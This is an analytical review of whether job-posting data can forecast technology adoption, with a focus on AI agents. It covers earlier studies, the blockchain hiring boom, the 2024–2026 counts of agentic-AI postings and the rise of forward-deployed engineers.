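
### Obliteration by incorporation

Employers eventually stop mentioning a technology that everyone uses. Kalyani and colleagues list this among their main caveats and call it "obliteration by incorporation", a term from the sociologist Robert Merton. They therefore study fairly recent technologies and leave out electricity and air conditioning, which few advertisements name even though nearly every office depends on them.

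The effect on an indicator is easy to see if we split the posting share into two parts:

posting share = share of jobs that use the technology × share of those jobs' advertisements that name it

This ignores advertisements that name a technology the job doesn't use. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Jobs that use it | Advertisements for those jobs that name it | Posting share |
|---|---|---|---|
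| New | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Spreading | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Common | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Universal | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

The posting share in the last column peaks when fewer than a third of jobs use the technology, then falls by 90% while use triples. The share could follow the same curve if employers had tried the technology and abandoned it, so a fall in mentions has no clear meaning without separate evidence of use.

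A rise in mentions of a technology is safer to interpret than a fall, though it understates growth once employers take the technology for granted. This may happen early with AI, since Magrini already reports that some employers consider AI skills too ordinary to mention. Employers will probably keep using specialised terms such as "AI agents" in advertisements for longer than "AI", but there is no reason to expect them to do so indefinitely.

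### The first AI hiring boom

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) is the published version of the study that introduced the idea of hiring "footprints". It applied the idea to the AI of the 2010s, which mostly made predictions or recognised images and speech. To focus on firms that use AI, the study excluded the information sector and professional and business services, which sell it. Among the remaining employers, AI vacancies rose from 2010 and accelerated sharply around 2015–16.

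The researchers then asked whether the growth had occurred where the work suited AI. They scored each establishment's exposure to AI (an establishment is a firm's operations in one local labour market) from the mix of occupations it had advertised in 2010–12, using three published indices of how well AI can do each occupation's tasks. On the index they trusted most, an establishment one standard deviation more exposed, roughly the gap between finance and mining, had about 16% more growth in AI vacancies by 2016–18. The estimate ranged from 9% to 17% depending on the controls.

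The other indices gave weaker results, so the choice of exposure score can evidently change which firms seem worth watching. One estimate fell from almost 7% to about 1% or less after the researchers accounted for sales and administrative jobs, and the sign of the third index's results depended on the controls.

Establishments more exposed to AI also advertised fewer non-AI jobs between 2014 and 2018, when AI hiring was surging. In the researchers' model, AI can raise or lower hiring, so the decline suggests that displacement outweighed any gain from lower costs. Again, the result held on the preferred index and mostly on the second, but not on the third. The researchers found no effect on employment across whole occupations and industries, and concluded that AI was still too small to have one.

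Acemoglu and colleagues found that the occupations a firm advertised in 2010–12 helped predict where AI hiring would grow. This is a forecast of job postings rather than of AI use. They studied postings because there was so little evidence on whether firms were adopting AI at all, which also meant they had nothing to check the postings against. They also note that Babina and colleagues, who tracked firms' investment in AI instead of their exposure to it, found that firms that invested grew faster than others.

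### Sixty years of newspaper advertisements

In *The changing nature of work in the US*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues describe a collection of about 8.7 million job advertisements published from 1940 to 2000 in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted mentions of specific computer technologies, including the UNIVAC and IBM 360 computers, the programming language COBOL and the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3. Names like these are much less ambiguous than "AI".

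As new technologies appeared in the advertisements, the jobs generally came to involve more analysis and less routine work. The exceptions were Microsoft Word and PowerPoint, whose appearance coincided with a shift away from analytical tasks. These findings describe how work changed alongside computers, but they don't show whether a company advertised for COBOL programmers before its computer arrived or some years afterwards.

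Atalay and Sarada (2020), in *Firm Technology Upgrading Through Emerging Work*, used an expanded version of the collection to test whether advertisements predicted anything about the firms that placed them. They measured how new each job title was when a firm advertised it. Comptometer operators, who worked mechanical calculators, were common from the 1940s to the 1960s and had vanished by 1980, so a firm seeking one in the 1970s was using outdated technology. The Philadelphia Fed's *Measuring technology adoption* summarizes the study and includes "web developer" and "telemarketer" among its examples of new titles.

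Listed companies whose job titles were one standard deviation newer had 4% faster sales growth over the next five years and 6% faster over the next ten. The newness of job titles helped predict sales growth even after the researchers accounted for existing measures of innovation such as patents. Firms that advertised disappearing jobs were more likely to close.

However, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Atalay and Sarada dated each title by its appearances across the whole period from 1940 to 2000. A reader in 1965 would have needed the newspapers of 1980 to know that "comptometer operator" was a dying title. Lightcast's backfilled skills have the same fault, though with months of hindsight rather than decades.

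The sample is also narrow, because the researchers could link only about 82,000 of the 5.2 million advertisements with usable titles to listed companies. Many employers withheld their names or advertised through agencies. Faster sales growth is indirect evidence of technology use, since well-run firms may both invent new jobs and sell more.

### Picking out machine learning

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through many industries, keeps improving and leads the industries that use it to make their own inventions. Economists usually identify one only after decades. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) tried to judge early whether machine learning is one, which is the kind of judgement forecasters need.

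The researchers looked for these three properties in 202 million US postings from January 2010 to October 2019. They measured breadth of use by how evenly a technology's postings were spread across industries, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has an equal share and 1 if one industry has all the postings. They measured continuing improvement by the number of research jobs that mentioned the technology and by those jobs' share of its postings. For invention in other industries, they calculated a second Gini coefficient for research jobs alone.

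They ranked 21 technologies from the "hype cycle" lists that Gartner has published since 1995. Machine learning overlapped heavily with data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing, so the researchers first used it to represent the whole group. The leading candidates in 2019 were as follows.

| Technology | Breadth across industries | Number of research jobs | Over 10% of its jobs in research? | Breadth of research jobs |
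|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Fifth | First | Yes | First |
| Cloud computing | Third | Second | No | Top five |
| Robotics | Second | Third | No | Top five |
| Telecommunications | First | Fourth | No | Top five |

Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that the machine-learning cluster was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. They judged 3D printing, nanotechnology, the internet of things and blockchain unlikely to qualify, at least in their form at the time. Quantum computing also ranked low, but they thought it was too young to assess.

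No one seems to have rerun the ranking with later data, but some of it can be checked against events. Machine learning was a good choice. The paper came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, and by early 2026 nearly a fifth of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The ranking within the cluster looks less accurate. Of the six technologies, only natural language processing showed none of the signs of a general-purpose technology, yet chatbots and AI agents grew out of that field. However, 54% of natural language processing postings in 2019 also mentioned machine learning, and the researchers argued for judging the cluster as a whole.

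Job postings helped to separate machine learning from rival technologies that were attracting similar claims, but did not identify it before experts had. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning would not have stood out in 2010, when only telecommunications did. The commercial promise of deep learning, the technique behind the later boom, became clear in 2012, after an image-recognition competition. By 2019 several economists were already calling machine learning a general-purpose technology.

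The researchers also tested, over the years 2015 to 2019, whether each technology's posting measures predicted its patents five years later. They controlled for the technology's earlier patents, because a field with many patents now will usually have many five years later. Postings still improved the prediction. The result was strong for the number of patents. It was weaker for the variety of fields the patents covered, and disappeared for that measure at a lag of six years.

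Part of that five-year lead comes from delays at the patent office. The test used approval dates, and patents are approved about three years after application on average. A posting five years before approval therefore appeared only about two years before a typical application. The researchers also stress that patents record inventions rather than use. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that postings can contain information about a technology's future that older data lack.

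### AI postings and later productivity

Evidence from Finland comes closer to showing whether firms used AI, because it includes their productivity, and a firm can hardly become more productive through AI it isn't using. In *Return of the Solow-paradox in AI?*, Bäck, Hajikhani and colleagues (2022) identified advertisements that asked for AI skills on a large Finnish job site between 2013 and 2019. For 721 firms, they compared productivity in each year from 2016 to 2019 with the firm's AI advertisements three years earlier.

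AI hiring was followed by higher productivity, but only in firms with 500 or more employees and only after at least three years. The earliest firms to advertise AI jobs did not become more productive and may have become less so.

Bäck and colleagues offer two explanations for the delay. The technology may have been immature, in which case firms that hired later would have had better tools and waited less. A lead time from the 2010s would then be too long for today's AI agents. Or each firm may have needed years to learn how to use AI and reorganise around it, no matter when it started. That delay would apply to agents too, although a firm that buys a finished product may have less to reorganise.

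The Finnish data can't show when a firm's AI went live. A firm that advertised in 2014 and became more productive in 2017 might have launched its system within six months and spent the rest of the time learning to use it, or it might have spent most of the three years building it. Only the time before launch counts as lead time for deployment.

### Skills that postings named before the standards did

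Standard descriptions of occupations change slowly, so employers may ask for a skill years before it is added to them. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, looked for such skills in 14 million online postings by Chinese listed companies from 2018 to 2022. They trained a language model to match sentences in the postings to a European list of 13,939 skills. They called a skill "forward-looking" for an occupation if it was missing from the occupation's standard description in 2018 but had been added by 2022.

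Companies with more AI patents named more forward-looking skills in their job advertisements, and such skills made up a larger share of their requirements. To test whether AI was the cause, the study used differences in how lenient patent examiners are. A company whose applications happen to go to lenient examiners gets more AI patents for reasons unrelated to its hiring, and these companies also named more skills of all kinds.

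Officials revise the classification only every few years, so being ahead of it is a weak test. The occupational descriptions were also American and the skill list European, so the study shows that Chinese employers asked for skills before foreign sources listed them, which may or may not reflect changes in Chinese workplaces. Companies with more AI patents also asked for more non-standard skills in general. A forecaster would want the hit rate, the proportion of all such skills that later became standard, but the study compares companies with one another instead.

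### Comparisons with spending and official statistics

A few studies compare job postings with independent information about what firms were doing. *Digital skill adoption and employment dynamics* (Jensen and Schneider, 2026) uses about 450,000 postings from more than 7,500 firms in Denmark between 2008 and 2019. For a quarter of the yearly observations, the data also include the firm's answers to an official survey of spending on information technology (IT).

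Firms that spent the largest share of their sales on IT were nearly 60% more likely to ask for digital skills than those that spent the smallest share, and more than twice as likely to ask for data science and AI skills. This suggests that employers who name a technology are often paying for it as well. But IT spending includes laptops and office software, and the researchers had no separate figure for AI spending.

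The comparison doesn't establish an order of events either. The survey covered many firms only in certain years, so Jensen and Schneider could not track how spending changed from year to year. They could test timing for employment because official registers record it every year. When the share of a firm's postings that sought digital skills rose by 10 percentage points, its workforce was about 0.6% larger the following year. Some of that increase may come from firms filling the advertised jobs.

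In *How dispersed are new technologies in the Australian job market?*, Bahar and Lane (2022) searched 8.5 million Australian job advertisements for 29 technologies and found that the share mentioning at least one rose from 4% in 2012 to 7% in 2020. Mentions of cloud computing increased slightly in 2020, and Australia's statistics agency reported greater use of cloud services at about the same time. If anything, this suggests that postings are a coincident indicator rather than a leading one, but agreement in a single pandemic year is very weak evidence.

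Electronic health records seem to offer a better test because the push to adopt them has a known date. In 2009 the United States passed the HITECH Act, which offered hospitals and doctors money to use them. Schwartz, Magoulas and Buntin (2013) examined the hiring that followed in *Tracking Labor Demand with Online Job Postings*. According to Healthcare IT News' *Health IT jobs on growth trajectory*, they found an 86% increase in monthly postings related to health records or clinical informatics.

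Here the postings clearly responded to a real plan to install technology. But they came after the law, and anyone who had read it already knew that hospitals would be buying these systems. The postings would have been useful only if they showed which hospitals would start using the systems first, or when. Checking this would require a launch date for each hospital, just as checking postings about AI agents would require a deployment date for each firm.

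### Blockchain hiring without much blockchain

Blockchain is the clearest case of job advertisements growing faster than use of the technology. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and in the late 2010s its promoters expected it to transform banking, trade and health care. Cryptonewz's *Crypto and Blockchain Jobs Have Increased By 26% Since 2018* (2019) cites Indeed figures showing that the share of postings related to bitcoin, cryptocurrency and blockchain rose by 26% in a year, after growth of 1,457% over four years.

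Actual use of blockchain was limited. eMarketer's *Is Blockchain Overhyped?* reports a Gartner survey of 3,160 chief information officers in spring 2017, in which 1% had adopted blockchain and 8% planned to do so soon. 451 Research's *Enterprise blockchain adoption is stalling* (2020) found that in finance, the industry that had been experimenting with blockchain the longest, 25% of firms were using it or running trials. American Banker's *Data* noted that very few organisations had adopted it for meaningful day-to-day use.

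Deloitte's *2018 global blockchain survey* (2018) found far higher adoption than Gartner's 1%. In it, 34% of respondents said their company already had a blockchain system in production, and another 41% expected to deploy one within a year. A year of growth can't plausibly explain the gap between the two surveys. They probably reached very different companies, or their respondents had different ideas of what counts as adoption. On Deloitte's figures, a forecast of "some system in production" could count as correct, but a forecast of routine use would have been a false alarm.

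The identity of the employers explains much of the mismatch. The consultancy BCG analysed online blockchain postings in 2019 and found that most came from accounting and consulting firms. IBM was the only technology company among the top five recruiters. The postings had also grown from a small base, which made percentage increases look large. They were evidence of what advisers hoped to sell, and many of the advisers' clients may never have got past a trial.

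The breadth of demand gave a better warning of blockchain's limits than growth in mentions did. Indeed's figures appeared in November 2019, just after the end of the period that Goldfarb and colleagues studied, so the two sources cover nearly the same labour market. Counts of job advertisements mentioning blockchain suggested a boom, but it ranked as an unlikely general-purpose technology when researchers considered how many industries were hiring for it and for what kind of work.

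## Mentions of AI agents in job advertisements since 2024

Job advertisements that mention AI agents have multiplied since 2024 but are still rare. About one in 430 US postings mentioned them in 2025. Like the blockchain boom, the increase started from almost nothing, and consultancies and technology suppliers are prominent among the employers. The postings are better evidence of who is building and selling agents than of who is running them.

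### The main series

The most direct measure comes from Lightcast, which groups AI skills into clusters. Its *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that the share of US job postings mentioning skills related to "agentic AI", a common name for AI agents and the software around them, rose from 0.06% in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025. Hatton and Lowney report over 86,000 such postings in 2025.

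Indeed's AI Tracker is broader and more up to date. The share of US postings that mention AI rose from 4.2% at the end of 2025 to nearly 5% at the end of February 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), and reached 5.4% by April (Indeed Hiring Lab, *US Labor Market Snapshot*, 2026). The tracker doesn't separate agents from other AI, so an advertisement for someone to build a refund agent counts the same as one for a statistician who uses machine learning.

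More recent monthly figures come from SEEK, an Australian company that runs job sites. Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* reports that the number of Australian advertisements mentioning AI skills rose by 72.6% in the year to October 2026, reaching 2.6% of all advertisements. Total advertisements fell by 6.4%, so the AI share grew by about 84%, from roughly 1.4%.

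Mentions of agentic AI in Australia rose by 220.7% over the same year and by 6.0% in October. The annual increase averages about 10% a month, compounded, so growth may be slowing, although one month is not enough to tell.

Overall mentions of AI have grown similarly in SEEK's other markets. In New Zealand, these mentions rose by 143% in the year to March 2026, to 2.9% of advertisements (Goldson, 2026, *Demand for AI Skills in NZ job ads jumps 143%*). In Malaysia, where SEEK operates as Jobstreet, the number of advertisements with at least one AI term grew more than tenfold between January 2024 and October 2026 (Zulkifli, 2026, *Iklan jawatan berkaitan AI di Malaysia melonjak lebih 10 kali ganda*).

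| Series | Country | What counts | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcast, agentic skills | United States | Any skill in the agentic cluster | 0.06% (2024) | 0.23% (2025) |
| Lightcast, all AI skills | United States | Any skill on the AI list | About 1.6% (2024) | 2.6% (2025) |
| Indeed AI Tracker | United States | Any AI keyword | 4.2% (December 2025) | 5.4% (April 2026) |
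| SEEK | Australia | Any AI term | About 1.4% (October 2025) | 2.6% (October 2026) |

The levels are not comparable because each company uses its own list of terms. Even analysts who use the same data can disagree. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) also relies on Lightcast, but finds that 2.8% of US postings in 2025 required AI skills.

Weak hiring elsewhere has helped to push up the shares. At the end of 2025, the number of US postings that mentioned AI was 134% above its level in February 2020, but still below its peak of early 2022, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The share nevertheless stood at a record, because employers were advertising fewer other jobs than in 2022. The effect is largest in technology, where total postings were 34% below their level in February 2020. Even if the number of technology postings mentioning AI had not changed at all, their share would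 have risen by half. (It actually rose by about 45%, so the share more than doubled.)

### An agentic cluster full of chatbots

The agentic cluster contains several terms that have little to do with agents. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists the cluster's ten most common terms.

| Term | US postings, 2024 | US postings, 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
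| Agentic AI | 151 | 16,541 | 110 |
| AI agents | 1,310 | 15,217 | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 5,535 | 14,376 | 2.6 |
| Conversational AI | 5,430 | 6,976 | 1.3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1,416 | 6,395 | 4.5 |
| Multi-agent systems | 1,635 | 5,461 | 3.3 |
| Chatbot | 2,316 | 4,596 | 2.0 |
| LangGraph | 194 | 4,294 | 22 |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | 549 | 3,366 | 6.1 |
| Agentic systems | 192 | 2,850 | 15 |

In 2024, "ChatGPT", "conversational AI" and "chatbot" accounted for 71% of the mentions of these ten terms, so the 0.06% from which the headline growth starts mostly reflects chatbot skills. By 2025, the three terms' share had dropped to 32%.

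The cluster's 280% growth thus understates how quickly agent vocabulary spread. Five of the terms clearly concern agents: "agentic AI", "AI agents", "multi-agent systems", "agentic systems" and LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Their combined mentions rose nearly thirteenfold, from about 3,500 to 44,400. But the cluster's 2025 level of 0.23% overstates demand for agent skills, because these five terms would account for only about half of the cluster even if no posting used more than one of them. Rarer agent terms would add some more.

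In the AI Index's counts, job postings naming ChatGPT rose by 160% and those naming chatbots by 98%. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, contrasts the rise of agents with a "decrease" in ChatGPT, conversational AI and chatbot skills, and Hatton and Lowney also write that postings mentioning "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" fell.

The confusion seems to come from a chart that shows ChatGPT falling from 25% to 16%. Stanford HAI labels these percentages as shares of AI job postings, but the 14,376 postings that mention ChatGPT are 16% of about 87,500. That is roughly the size of the agentic cluster, whereas about a million US postings asked for AI skills of any kind. ChatGPT's share fell only within the cluster, because agent terms grew faster. PwC finds that all US AI postings grew by 66%, so "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" probably appeared in a larger share of them, and only "conversational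 AI" in a smaller share.

### Recounting 2024 with a list from 2026

Lightcast created the agentic cluster for the 2026 edition of the AI Index. The update added 24 skills to the list, bringing the total to more than 300 in ten clusters. The growth may therefore be a result of the longer list rather than a change in hiring.

The increase from 0.06% to 0.23% is a like-for-like comparison. The AI Index gives 2024 counts for the new terms and charts the agentic cluster back to 2010, so Lightcast must have reclassified its old postings, as it usually does.

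Other revisions to the US data appear small. In Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025), more than 66,000 postings in 2024 mentioned generative AI and nearly 6,300 mentioned prompt engineering. The 2026 edition gives 65,557 and 6,152 for the same year, changes of one or two per cent, which are minor compared with a fourfold rise.

Comparisons between countries need more caution. In January 2026 Lightcast added national job sources that raised its 2025 count of new postings by an estimated 30% in the Netherlands and 3% in the United Kingdom. Lightcast's list of affected countries does not include the United States. Lightcast also introduced a new model for tagging skills in November 2025, but only for German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch.

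Recounting postings can't correct for changes in vocabulary. Only 151 US postings used the phrase "agentic AI" in 2024. If another 5,000 postings that year sought people to build "autonomous assistants" or "LLM workflows", demand for agent skills would have grown about fivefold, not thirteenfold. Nobody knows how many such postings there were, so the 10,854% increase that the AI Index reports for "agentic AI" mostly measures how much more widely employers used the phrase.

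The agentic cluster also leaves out some agent work. Programmers build agents with the toolkits AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, but the skill lists in Stanford HAI's appendix put AutoGen under machine learning and Semantic Kernel under natural language processing. An advertisement that named only AutoGen would therefore not count as agentic. The cluster does include ChatGPT, so an advertisement for a copywriter who knows ChatGPT would count.

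SEEK's series may also exaggerate growth because, as the company's economist Chapman explains in *The SEEK AI Gauge*, SEEK adds terms as they emerge and become relevant.

The US figures also come late for an early warning. The AI Index came out in April 2026, so a forecaster who relied on it learned of the 2025 surge several months after the year had ended. SEEK's figures are much more useful for this purpose because they are monthly.

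### Who advertises for agent skills

Large companies place a disproportionate share of agentic postings. Hatton and Lowney find that the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, placed about 30% of them, compared with 12% of all postings. The top 100 firms placed about 13% of agentic postings. The leading recruiters include Amazon, Microsoft, KPMG and Accenture.

AI hiring in general is even more concentrated. According to Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines*, 1% of companies account for 90% of AI-related postings. A few employers can therefore change the national figure substantially, and a hiring freeze at two or three of them could be mistaken for a loss of interest in agents.

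Six of the ten occupations that most often mention agentic skills are technical, including AI engineers, software developers and machine-learning engineers. Employers usually advertise this work under familiar job titles and rarely use new ones such as "AI orchestrator". The median advertised salary for postings that mention agentic skills was $153,000, compared with $141,000 for AI postings overall, which also suggests that employers want specialists to build agents rather than clerical staff to use them.

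Mentions of LangGraph, a tool for building agents, are a clearer sign that an employer is building agents than mentions of "agentic AI", which can appear in a company's description of itself. Someone who builds an agent may need to know LangGraph well, while an accounts assistant might use an agent every day without hearing of it. Mentions of LangGraph rose 22-fold in 2025, faster than mentions of "AI agents", so fashionable wording alone is unlikely to explain the growth in building.

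It is harder to tell who will use the agents these engineers build. A bank that hires a LangGraph developer probably wants agents for its own operations, while Microsoft or Accenture may hire one to build agents for customers. The Fortune 1000 includes both kinds of company, and Hatton and Lowney don't publish separate figures for the two cases.

Hiring by companies that build AI agents has no fixed relationship to how much those agents are used. A company might hire ten engineers to build a refund agent, and the number of postings would be the same whether one retailer or ten thousand bought it. Changes in the number of postings that mention AI agents could still precede changes in deployment across the economy, but the number itself is a poor guide to how much work agents will do.

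The resemblance to blockchain is limited, however, because Anthropic's records already show customers using agents for real work. A forecaster therefore can't dismiss the current postings as evidence only of hoped-for sales.

### Mentions in marketing, finance and operations

The data allow a more optimistic reading. Hatton and Lowney point out that hiring for generative AI also began in engineering before it spread to marketing, operations and other fields. If AI mentions are now spreading from ads for people who build the technology to ads for people who use it, that might mark the start of routine use.

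Indeed's figures show AI mentions spreading across US occupations. In marketing, the share of postings that mention AI rose from 8.4% at the start of 2025 to 14.9% at the end. In human resources, it doubled from 4.4% to 8.8%. In December, the share was 6% in accounting and 45% in data and analytics, the highest group. The pattern is similar in Australia, where 15.5% of advertisements for information and communication technology jobs and 8.9% of those for marketing and communications mentioned AI skills in October 2026. But The Nightly's *SEEK data reveals AI boom could create more entry level jobs* describes healthcare, construction and hospitality as largely unaffected.

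Much of the rise in AI mentions in marketing postings probably reflects use of AI. Indeed Hiring Lab studied the words around AI mentions and found that more than 60% of the marketing postings that mentioned AI concerned building it or using it directly. The researchers thought people in these jobs were more likely to write prompts than to develop models. If the 60% share still held in December 2025, about 9% of marketing postings that month involved building or using AI directly.

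But these postings are evidence of adoption, and they probably appeared after the tools did. They don't show whether any system in the department acts without approval.

Insurance postings are a slightly better hint of autonomous deployment. More than 40% of those that mentioned AI fell into the category of AI-powered services and tools, which consists mainly of customer-service chatbots. Some of these systems may already be dealing with policyholders on their own. However, the category includes both chatbots that answer questions about claims and much more autonomous agents that pay them.

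Another ambiguity in the figures for finance is that counts by industry include the software engineers whom banks hire to build AI. In Stanford HAI's industry count, AI skills appeared in 5.3% of US postings in finance and insurance in 2025, up from 3.3% a year earlier. Indeed's 6% for accounting is a count by occupation, so it is more relevant to the use of AI.

PwC provides the most evidence for the optimistic reading. It classifies a posting as an "AI developer" job if it asks for any advanced AI skill, and as an "AI user" job if it asks only for AI literacy or applied skills. User jobs grew 68.1% in the United States in 2025, or about 427,000 postings, while developer jobs grew 50.2%, or about 44,000. These figures imply eight user postings for every developer posting.

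On this evidence, most AI hiring is for jobs that use AI rather than build it. But the same figures imply that user jobs made up about 88% of AI postings in 2024 and 89% in 2025, so their share barely changed in the year agentic postings surged. PwC's categories also cover all AI, and "applied" skills may include assembling an agent from ready-made parts. Agentic postings are less than a tenth of the total, so almost all of them could be for building jobs and the overall split would still look much the same.

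Demand for programming skills suggests some movement away from building AI systems. The number of US AI postings that list Python, their most common specialised skill, rose by nearly 30% from 2024 to 2025. AI postings overall grew about twice as fast, so a smaller share of them now list Python. Lightcast instead emphasises growth in skills such as Amazon Web Services and workflow management, and concludes that AI has moved from experimentation to execution. But its figures for those two skills compare 2025 with 2013–15, so they can't show that the move happened recently.

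Demand for operational skills has risen more suddenly. Magrini's *Emerging skills in AI jobs* finds that demand for "cross-functional collaboration" in AI postings nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2025, then more than doubled in the fourth. Demand for "operational efficiency" and "stakeholder management" rose similarly. Magrini interprets this as a sign that AI is becoming embedded in organisations. That may be right, but work rarely changes that much in six months, and chatbots and corporate templates add phrases like these to advertisements. Without a check on how often the same phrases appeared in non-AI postings, the finding is weak evidence of deployment.

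Product names may be more informative than general skills, because an employer that asks for experience with a particular product has probably bought it or is about to. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that mentions of Claude in SEEK's Australian advertisements rose by 274% in the third quarter of 2026, and mentions of Gemini, Google's AI model, by 156%. But both names cover chatbots as well as the models behind agents, so a forecaster can't tell which the employer is using unless the advertisement describes the task.

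## New job titles and the hiring pages of AI companies

A job title is a cleaner signal than a skill mention because it describes little besides the job. Employers can put "AI" in a slogan or a legal notice, as many did in Ontario, but they have less reason to put it in a pharmacist's job title.

However, job titles miss most AI-related postings. Hatton and Lowney report that AI occupations accounted for 0.3% of job postings in the first quarter of 2026, but only 7% of "AI adoption". They appear to use "adoption" to mean postings that ask for AI skills, not firms that use AI. If so, the two figures imply that about 4% of all postings asked for AI skills, and that a search by occupation would have missed about 93% of those.

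New technology doesn't always produce new occupations. Hatton and Lowney point out that "social media" was a skill in marketing jobs before "social media manager" became a separate job, whereas email changed office work without creating any "email writers". They think agents could either create new occupations or only change existing ones. So far, one new title connected with agents has become common enough to study.

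### The forward-deployed engineer

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, created the role of forward-deployed engineer for its early customers in intelligence and defence. According to LinkUp, these customers couldn't share their data freely or explain exactly what they needed, so Palantir sent engineers to write the software on site. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief remembers coining the title in 2007, while the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz dates it to 2011.

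Until 2016, Palantir had more forward-deployed engineers, who built many capabilities for one customer, than ordinary engineers, who built one capability for many customers (Orosz, 2025, *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*).

AI companies have revived the role because an agent needs similar work before it is useful. If our retailer bought a refund agent this way, the supplier's engineers would connect it to the order database and the payment system, and write down the exceptions the clerk knows by heart. According to Rijo, OpenAI's engineers in this role write code directly on the customer's systems, which its solutions architects rarely do. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sends these engineers in groups of five or six for about 45 days.

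The duties in the advertisements vary. Orosz found that many start-ups also use these engineers to win customers. If a buyer doubts that a product will work with its systems, the sales team offers an engineer to help. A posting may therefore appear before the customer has signed anything. In that case, the lead time is longer and deployment is less certain.

Many of the advertisements concern agents. Google Cloud advertised for someone to build "bespoke agentic solutions", and PubMatic, an advertising-technology company, wanted an engineer to build agents for its own platform. But *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) quotes a Palantir listing that describes handling large data sets and coding a custom web app, so the job title alone is not evidence of autonomous AI.

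The title "forward-deployed engineer" is also losing what precision it had. Piotr Kraus, who used to do the job at Palantir, complains in LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026) that many organisations now use it for anyone who deals with customers and is slightly technical.

### Tracing the growth figures

Most published growth figures come from a few data providers, but articles often repeat them without the original source or the starting date. For example, PYMNTS's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Emerge as One of AI's Fastest-Growing Jobs* credits an 800% rise in 2025 to the *Financial Times*, and Salesforce credits the same finding to Indeed and the *Financial Times*.

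*Business Insider* first published another Indeed figure, for the year to April 2026, which later appeared in LeadDev's article and Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). IANS covers Indeed's Indian data in *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026). Lightcast gave its counts to Fore and to IT Brew for *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?*.

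| Data from | Reported by | What grew | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | PYMNTS, Salesforce | Monthly listings | January to September 2025 | Over 800% |
| Indeed | Exponent, LeadDev | Postings, from 643 to 5,330 | April 2025 to April 2026 | 729% |
| Indeed, India | IANS | Postings | June 2025 to June 2026 | 1,807% |
| Lightcast | IT Brew | Postings | 2023 to 2024 | Fivefold |
| Lightcast | Fore | Postings | January–August 2025 to January–August 2026 | Over 1,000% |
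| LinkUp | LinkUp | Active listings, from about 300 to over 5,000 | 2022–23 to early 2026 | Over 1,500% |

LinkUp's article dates the rise from 300 to 5,000 listings both to "the last year" and to the period since 2022. The figure of 300 is the level in 2022 and 2023, and Lightcast's count had already quintupled in 2024, so growth in the last year alone was probably less than fifteenfold. LinkUp also counts listings that use the term anywhere in the description, so its series is partly a count of mentions.

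The Lightcast figures are hard to reconcile. Fore also reports a rise of more than 4,600% since 2023, which would make the 2026 count about 47 times the 2023 count and 11 times the 2025 count. The 2025 count would then be only about four times the 2023 count, below the fivefold level that IT Brew reports for 2024. The comparison may be between eight months of 2026 and all of 2023, or Lightcast may have reclassified its postings in between.

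LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (2026) reports another popular figure, 42-fold growth since 2023 in jobs created worldwide. Other sources often describe it as growth in job postings.

All the series show demand growing very quickly from a tiny base, though growth may have slowed by early 2026. If Indeed's two figures that appear to be global cover the same postings, and growth during 2025 was steady, the count rose by about 32% a month up to September 2025 and by about 11% a month from then until April. The numbers are still small. LinkUp counts between seven and eight million active job listings in the United States, so even if all 5,000 of its forward-deployed listings were American, they would make up about one in 1,500.

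Postings are also a poor guide to how many of these engineers are at work, because companies can transfer staff or acquire other firms without advertising jobs. Microsoft's new division for embedding engineers with customers has 6,000 people, more than all the postings that Indeed counted in April. Gergely Orosz reports in *The Pulse* that OpenAI's deployment business gained another 150 such engineers by buying a company called Tomoro.

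An advertisement may not lead to a hire. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, finds that technology companies' openings for engineers worldwide rose 44% from January 2024, while hiring of engineers in the United States fell 17%. The two figures cover different places, but Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to hire. Recruiters tell LeadDev that few people have the experience to be forward-deployed engineers, so some of the growth in postings may come from employers readvertising unfilled jobs.

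### More agents, or more work per agent?

The surge might mean that suppliers are putting many more agents into operation. It might also mean that agents are so hard to install that suppliers need more people to serve the same number of customers. The two explanations are compatible, as a simple identity shows:

installations completed = engineers at work × installations per engineer

Postings are evidence only about the number of engineers. A team of five or six that finishes a project every 45 days, the pace AWS describes, completes about eight a year, or 1.5 per engineer. If each of Indeed's 5,330 postings led to one hire and everyone worked at that pace, the new engineers would complete nearly 8,000 projects a year. If each project took 90 days instead, they would complete fewer than 4,000, but the postings would be the same. Some of those projects would also produce a chatbot, or an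 agent that needs approval for every action.

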